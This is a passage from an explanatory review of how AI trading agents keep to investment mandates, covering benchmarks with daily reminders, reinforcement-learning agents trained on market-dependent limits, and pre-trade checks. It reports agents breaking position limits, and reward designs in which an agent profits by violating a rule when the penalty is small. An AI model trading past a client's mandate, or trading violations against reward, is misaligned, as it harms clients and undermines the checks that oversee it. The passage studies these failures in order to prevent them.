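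### Repeating the mandate every day

*FinPersona-Bench* (Safder, Gull and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents keep to a mandate over 200 simulated trading days. Each of 18 models managed $10,000, divided between cash and one risky asset, under three profiles based on personality types. The "guardian investor" wants security, the "system architect" trusts a long-term model, and the "momentum commander" wants growth.

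The researchers ran every profile in three markets: a flat market where prices gave no useful signal, a crash where the price fell below the asset's true value, and a bubble where it rose far above that value. The agents could not see the true value. Each agent ran once with its instructions only in the system prompt and once with a short reminder of its mandate added to each day's market data.

| Market | Average result | Without reminders | With daily reminders |
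|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Distance from the target share of cash | 39.1 points | 34.2 points |
| Crash | Largest fall from a peak | 26.2% | 22.9% |
| Bubble | Decisions consistent with the true value | 85.9% | 78.4% |

The averages combine opposite effects. In the flat market, reminders brought the guardian closer to its target with 17 of the 18 models, but moved the commander further from its target with 16. The commander's reminder includes "Do not hesitate" and "CHASE THE BIG WINS", which encourages trading when there is no trend to follow. In the crash, reminders increased the losses of six models, most of them small. Qwen2.5-7B was the worst affected, and its largest fall was 59% deeper with reminders.

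The reminders also add new orders to the mandate. In the published prompts, the starting instructions describe a personality and a trading style, but the guardian's reminder, for example, includes the order "Buy insurance". The comparison therefore mixes the effect of repetition with the effect of extra instructions. Still, the wording seems to matter more than the presence of added text. When Safder and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a neutral legal notice of the same length every day in the flat market, its behaviour changed much less than it did with the reminders for the guardian and the commander.

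### "Security" as 100% cash

To score the flat market, the researchers turned each profile into a target share of cash: 100% for the guardian, 50% for the architect and 20% for the commander. None of these targets appears in the profiles.

The guardian's target doesn't match its instructions well. The instructions state a preference for "Index Funds, Bonds, and sector leaders that have survived recessions", so a portfolio that followed them would hold some of these. The simulation offers no bonds or insurance, so cash is the only safe choice, but even a cautious investor might put some money into the one available asset. The encoding counts every dollar invested as a deviation from the target.

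A different target would change which models score best. With reminders, five models stayed entirely in cash for all 200 days and scored perfectly, while Sonnet held 27% in cash on average and missed the 100% target by 73 points. If the target were 60%, the five would miss it by 40 points and Sonnet by about 33, assuming its cash never rose above 60%. Cai and colleagues excluded a model from their results for leaving nearly all its money in cash, the behaviour that scores highest on FinPersona-Bench.

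But the encoding does not explain everything. Without reminders, Sonnet's guardian kept only about 10% in cash and put the rest into one risky asset, a portfolio few clients would consider secure.

When the researchers replaced the guardian's personality with two sentences that included the numerical cash target, the deviation disappeared. All three models they tested held 100% cash throughout, with or without reminders. That target is easy because the agent can meet it by doing nothing. A target of 40% would be a better test, since the agent would have to trade to return to it whenever prices moved.

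The score for the bubble conflicts with the guardian's target of 100% cash. It counts holding only cash as an error on any day when the price is below the true value, so a guardian that followed its target perfectly would lose marks on those days. Safder and colleagues acknowledge that this score does not measure compliance with the mandate. Some of the measured harm from reminders in the bubble may therefore come from agents obeying the mandate.

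### Does a mandate fade over time?

Safder and colleagues argue that a mandate loses influence as market data build up in the model's context, the text it processes before each decision. They call this "mandate salience decay". Their main evidence is that, in the crash, the gap in losses between agents with and without reminders was 4.4 times as large in the last quarter of the simulation as in the first. They say a fixed difference in caution would have produced a constant gap.

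However, by the study's definition, the agents without reminders have no growing context. Each is a "stateless predictor" that receives the same instructions every day, plus that day's data. Unless the code differs from this definition, the prompt on day 200 contains no more old market data than the prompt on day 1.

A fixed difference in caution also makes the gap in losses grow as prices keep falling. Suppose one agent puts 70% of its money into the asset, another puts in 60%, and neither trades again. After the price has fallen 5%, they have lost 3.5% and 3% of their money, a gap of 0.5 percentage points. After it has fallen 22%, they have lost 15.4% and 13.2%, a gap of 2.2 points, which is 4.4 times as large.

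The drift in the flat market may have an equally simple cause. An agent that starts in cash and invests 1% of its remaining cash every day will have only 13% of its portfolio in cash after 200 days, even though its instructions influence it as much on the last day as on the first.

A longer run supports this explanation. When the researchers extended Sonnet's simulation to 800 days, the guardian's average cash holding fell from 27% to about 5%. The model probably didn't forget the mandate, because it received a reminder before each decision. Many small purchases could have reduced the cash this far, just as two small orders can together exceed an issuer limit. A minimum cash holding, such as "hold at least 60% in cash", would address this better than another reminder to be careful, provided that software checks it before each purchase.

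Instructions may still lose influence in agents that do keep a long history. Safder and colleagues cite earlier research in which models followed instructions less closely as the surrounding text grew. LiveMACE cannot show whether this happens, because each round was a new run of the agent with fresh instructions, and Qwen broke the cap on the first day.

A firm could test its agent by taking the account and market data from, say, day 150 and asking for a decision twice, once with the full history and once without it. It would need to repeat this with data from many different days, because a single pair of answers may differ by chance. If the agent breaks the mandate more often with the history, the firm can start a new session each day and supply only the current holdings, the mandate and any records the agent needs.

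Developers have released stronger models since both studies, and these would probably make fewer mistakes like GPT-5.4's with SOL. But a stronger model still cannot know what a client means by "security", or how quickly it should correct a passive breach, if the mandate doesn't say. Newer tests also need limits that match the rules they are based on. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (November 2026), a benchmark set in simulated economies, gives 20% as an example of a position limit and traces it to EU and Chinese fund rules. The EU directive normally allows a fund to hold at most 5% or 10% of its assets in one issuer, so an agent could pass with a position that many real funds are not allowed to hold.

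## Training an agent to keep to its mandate

A developer can also train an agent until it tends to choose permitted portfolios without having the mandate in its prompt. In reinforcement learning, a program makes many decisions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward, such as the day's return, after each one. The training software then adjusts the program so that decisions with high rewards become more likely.

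*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, November 2026) uses this method to teach an agent six rules. The agent is a small neural network, not a language model. Each day it divides its money among ten exchange-traded funds: five in shares, three in bonds, one in gold and one in silver. It cannot hold cash, borrow or bet on falling prices. The researchers trained it on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested it on data from January 2021 to May 2026.

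### Limits that depend on the state of the market

The limits change with a daily label that describes the market.

| Rule | Bull | Bear | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration (Herfindahl-Hirschman index) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Least in shares | 40% | 15% | 0% |
| Most in shares | 80% | 50% | 30% |
| Least in bonds | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Most in bonds | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Least in commodities | 0% | 5% | 15% |

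No fixed portfolio can satisfy all three columns, because the rules require at least 40% in shares in a bull market and allow at most 30% in a crisis. So the agent has to trade when the label changes.

The label comes from a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the market is always in one of three unobserved states. It infers the current state from eight measures, including volatility, recent losses and the VIX index of expected volatility. Yıldız and colleagues named the state with the highest average VIX "crisis" and whichever of the other two had higher share returns "bull".

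Some real limits also depend on market conditions. The Federal Register's *Investment Company Names* (2023) requires American funds whose names suggest a focus, such as technology, to keep 80% of their assets in that focus "under normal circumstances". Each fund decides which circumstances are normal. A fund that departs from the 80% generally has 90 days to return to it. The SEC (2025) set the compliance date at June 11, 2026, for larger fund groups and December 11, 2026, for smaller ones.

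A statistical model provides the test for normal circumstances that the Unilever contract lacked, but, as with Woodford's liquidity model, new input data could change the result. A crisis day could become a bull day, raising the cap on shares from 30% to 80%. The model's labels broadly agree with a stress index from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, but the rank correlation is only 0.65, so a mandate that used the index would probably have applied its crisis limits on different days. The mandate should therefore name the model and its data.

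### How a limit becomes a training signal

A pass-or-fail check gives the training software little information, because an agent with 31% in shares and one with 60% both fail the crisis limit. Yıldız and colleagues instead measure each rule's slack, the distance from its limit. Slack is the limit minus the holding for a maximum, and the holding minus the limit for a minimum. Negative slack means a violation.

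A formula then turns the slack *s* into a score between 0 and 1:

score = S(50 × min(*s*, 0.02)) / S(50 × 0.02), where S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

S is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. For the 30% cap on shares in a crisis, the formula gives these scores:

| Held in shares | Slack | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −10 points | 0.01 |
| 35% | −5 points | 0.10 |
| 32% | −2 points | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0 | 0.68 |
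| 28% or less | 2 points or more | 1 |

The score improves with every step toward the limit, which shows the agent which way to move the portfolio. A holding of exactly 30% complies but scores only 0.68. This encourages the agent to leave a margin of two points, beyond which the score doesn't increase.

The software multiplies the scores for the six rules to estimate the probability that a portfolio complies. During training the agent varies its choices at random to explore alternatives, so the software draws eight variations for each situation and averages their estimates. If *P* is that average, training minimises

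loss = return loss + λ × (−ln *P*)

The return loss falls as the agent earns more, and λ sets the weight of compliance. Suppose λ is 0.15 and all eight variations hold 35% in shares during a crisis but meet the other rules comfortably. The compliance term is then 0.15 × 2.27, or 0.34. It falls to 0.06 if they hold 30%, and to zero at 28%.

### Compliance and returns from 2021 to 2026

In the test, no software corrected the trained agents' portfolios. The figures for trained agents are averages of five training runs. The Sharpe ratio here is return divided by volatility, without subtracting the interest on cash.

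| Portfolio | Days in violation | Crisis days in violation | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trained only for return | 96.2% | 100% | 115.7% | 0.76 |
| The same, with the market label as an input | 97.9% | 98.1% | 92.2% | 0.69 |
| Agent with a penalty in its reward | 33.4% | 56.5% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| Agent with the new compliance term | 4.8% | 25.2% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| Equal split among the ten funds | 7.2% | 100% | 69.5% | 0.88 |
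| Rule-following portfolio | 0% | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

The new term reduced the number of days with violations to about 65 of roughly 1,350. The remaining violations were also smaller, with a median of 4.6 percentage points, compared with about 20 for the agents without constraints. The unconstrained agents earned far more on average, but their returns varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point.

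The rule-following portfolio needed no training. An ordinary program starts from an equal split, looks up the day's label and moves to the nearest permitted portfolio. An equal split puts 50% in shares, 30% in bonds and 20% in commodities, which satisfies both the bull and the bear limits, so the program changes its holdings only in a crisis. It complied every day by construction. It also had a better Sharpe ratio than any agent trained with constraints, and a return 18 points above that of the agent with the new term. (The agent with the reward penalty earned about the same return but broke the rules on a third of days.)

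Yıldız and colleagues attribute their agent's low return to a cautious mandate in a period when shares did well. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rule-following portfolio obeyed the same mandate. They also report that random variation in training was so large that the agent never learned which funds to prefer within each group. So it learned most of the mandate but little about choosing investments. There may have been little to learn from the past, since an allocation optimised on the training data within each label's limits returned only 31.0% in the test.

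The equal split is also a useful check on the 4.8% figure. It took no account of the crisis limits, yet it broke the rules on only 7.2% of days because crises were rare. The trained agent's real achievement was complying on about three-quarters of crisis days, though this varied a lot between runs.

### Penalties and built-in limits

If an agent's reward includes a penalty for breaking a rule, the agent can still gain by breaking it when the expected return exceeds the penalty. Suppose an agent expects to earn an extra 0.03% a day by holding 60% in shares instead of the permitted 30%. If the penalty is 0.02% a day, the agent still expects to gain 0.01% each day it breaks the rule. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty turns a hard requirement into a trade-off. They add that somebody can weaken the requirement by lowering the penalty, which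 looks like a routine adjustment of training settings. If somebody instead raises the limit in the mandate from 30% to 40%, anyone who reads it can see the change.

Yıldız and colleagues' formula adds a return term to a compliance term with a fixed weight, so a large enough gain can still outweigh a violation, although they say their method does not trade violations against return. Their method probably works better than a reward penalty because the compliance term shows how each holding affects compliance, while a penalty shows only that a decision turned out badly.

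The comparison may also overstate the new method's advantage. The researchers report results for six values of λ but only one strength of the reward penalty. Violations fell from 22.9% at the lowest λ to a plateau near 5% at higher values. A stronger penalty might have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

Ramirez and colleagues recommend methods that work with the limit itself. One of these, the Lagrangian method, raises the penalty while the agent is breaking the rule and lowers it when the agent is inside the limit. *Augmented Lagrangian Risk-constrained Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization (Student Abstract)* (Enkhsaikhan and Jo, 2025) uses a version of this method to limit value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on rare bad days. Its agent had no violations in the test, while four others had between 28 and 187. It earned 35.7% a year,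 compared with 40.3% for the most profitable of the others.

An agent that breaks no rules in testing may still break them on other data, and many of these methods limit only an average. Li, Ke and Cao (2026), in *Beyond ESG Scores*, trained agents with budgets for average exposure to environmental, social and governance risks. In their test on 30 American shares, every method exceeded a budget by at least 74% on its worst day. A mandate that caps a holding at 5% applies every day, so keeping the average within 5% would not satisfy it.

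Other researchers design the agent so that it cannot choose a forbidden portfolio. *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds minimum and maximum allocations into the set of available actions. In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) add a final network layer that converts any output into a permitted portfolio.

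That layer avoids a problem with ordinary projection during training. With a 25% cap, projection can turn proposals of 40% and 60% into the same portfolio with the same reward, so the software cannot learn which proposal was closer to a good one. Schneider and Kuhn shrink proposals smoothly, so that different proposals lead to different portfolios. With 11 assets and a 25% cap on each, their method averaged a Sharpe ratio of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for ordinary projection.

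Their method requires that any mix of two permitted portfolios is also permitted, and the six rules under each label meet this condition. The method should therefore eliminate the violations that remained in the November study. The resulting portfolios can approach a limit but never reach it, which is usually an advantage because it leaves room for price movements.

### Why train an agent that still needs a check?

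Yıldız and colleagues call it "non-negotiable" that a firm check the agent's portfolios before trading. They still argue for training the agent on the mandate, because an agent that has never learned it keeps proposing portfolios that the check must change. On their figures, a check would have had to change such an agent's portfolio almost every day, but the trained agent's only about one day in twenty, and usually by less. The fund would then mostly hold the trained agent's portfolios as proposed. However, the study did not test the agent together with a check, so it does not show whether the combination would beat the rule-following portfolio.

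Zarei, MohammadpourAzari and Habibi (2026) tested such a combination in *Conformal Risk Certificates for Portfolio Optimization Under Uncertainty*, using nine American sector funds from 2019 to 2023. Their limit is a maximum estimated loss that tightens when a language model finds signs of stress in the day's news. The trained agent broke the limit on 4.05% of days and earned 12.7% a year. A gate that corrected only forbidden portfolios eliminated the violations and lowered the return to 11.7%. Running the correction every day, even on permitted portfolios, lowered it to 10.9%. Here too, an equal split across the funds never broke the limit and earned about 12% a year.

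Training also leaves violations that only a check can stop. The 4.8% figure applies to an agent that has stopped exploring, and Yıldız and colleagues say that random variation increases violations. Other methods allow forbidden choices during training. *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a ban on short selling (betting that a price will fall) only to the average of the agent's random choices. Individual choices may break the ban during training, but the finished agent uses the average and complies. *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Reinforcement Learning Problems for a Markov Regime-Switching System* (2026) shows that this approach can find the best permitted strategy even when market conditions change. Forbidden choices are harmless in a simulation, but an agent that kept learning this way with a client's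 money would place forbidden orders unless a check stopped them.

Mandates also change. If trustees lower the crisis cap on shares from 30% to 20%, a programmer can update a Cedar rule in minutes, while a trained agent must be retrained and retested. Nobody can read the cap in the agent's network, so trustees can judge its compliance only from its behaviour.

### Violations after a change of label

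The agent with the new term broke rules more often just after the label changed. With λ at 0.10, it broke a rule on 22.3% of days in the first three days of each bull period, compared with 7.5% of later bull days. For crises the figures were 25.6% and 12.4%, although the test contained only about 18 of those early crisis days. The agent was slow to buy shares when a bull market began and to sell them when a crisis began.

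This may be partly because the agent's input covers six days, so on the first day of a crisis, five of the six labels still show a different market state. Yıldız and colleagues blame part of it on a delay in detecting the new state, but that explanation is less likely because the agent receives the same label that decides which limits apply. If the label were late, the new limits would also apply late, and the agent could still comply with the limits in force.

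The client may not want an immediate response. If the $100 million example fund held 50% in shares when the label changed to crisis, it would have to sell $20 million of them that day, probably after prices had fallen. If the label changed back a week later, the fund would have to buy shares again. These trades have no transaction costs in the simulation. A mandate could instead apply new limits only after a label has lasted three days, and then allow ten business days to reach them. Many of the early violations would then not count as breaches.

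### Complying without adapting

In an early version of the study, the agent held nearly the same portfolio under all three labels. The limits for the labels overlapped, so one portfolio could satisfy them all. Yıldız and colleagues call this the safe-harbor effect. They removed it by changing the limits until no portfolio could satisfy all three sets of limits.

They then reversed the change in stages. As the overlap grew, the gap between the agent's shareholdings in different market states shrank from 26 percentage points to one. Violations fell from 4.8% to zero, partly because the limits had also become looser. A client who looked only at compliance would therefore have preferred an agent that barely responded to the market.

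A small change to the mandate would create such an overlap. If the crisis cap on shares were 45% instead of 30%, a portfolio of 42% shares, 35% bonds and 23% commodities would comply under every label. Software can check for an overlap before training begins, with almost no computation.

Whether the overlap is a fault depends on what the client wanted. If the limits exist only to rule out extremes, holding one portfolio throughout is faithful to the mandate and saves trading costs. If the client expected the manager to reduce risk in a crisis, the mandate should require it, for example: "The manager shall hold 55–65% in shares in a bull market, 30–40% in a bear market and 10–20% in a crisis." An agent would have to adapt to satisfy that clause, but its success would depend heavily on the label given to the market.

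### Obedience to limits that people chose

Yıldız and colleagues wrote the limits themselves, as a simplified version of what an institution might use, and revised them when the agent did not adapt. Their results show how well an agent obeys the encoded limits, but not whether those limits reflect any client's wishes. The study by Zarei and colleagues has the same limitation. They set the loss limit using hand-chosen weights and a language model's reading of the news, then count violations against that same limit.

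The crisis limits in the November study permit some odd portfolios. An agent could put 50% in silver, 30% in long-term government bonds and 20% in energy shares. The concentration index would be 0.38, below the cap of 0.40, and the portfolio would meet the other five rules. The researchers loosened the concentration cap in a crisis so that the agent could hold more in defensive assets, but they set no maximum for commodities. A pension trustee would probably not regard a fund with half its money in silver as defensive. Better training would not prevent the agent from choosing this portfolio, because it already complies with the limits.

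Trustees can look for such gaps before anyone trains an agent. For each label, an optimizer can find the permitted portfolio with the highest volatility, the one with the most in a single fund, and the one that would have lost the most in a past crash. If the trustees would refuse to hold even one of these portfolios, the limits need another rule.
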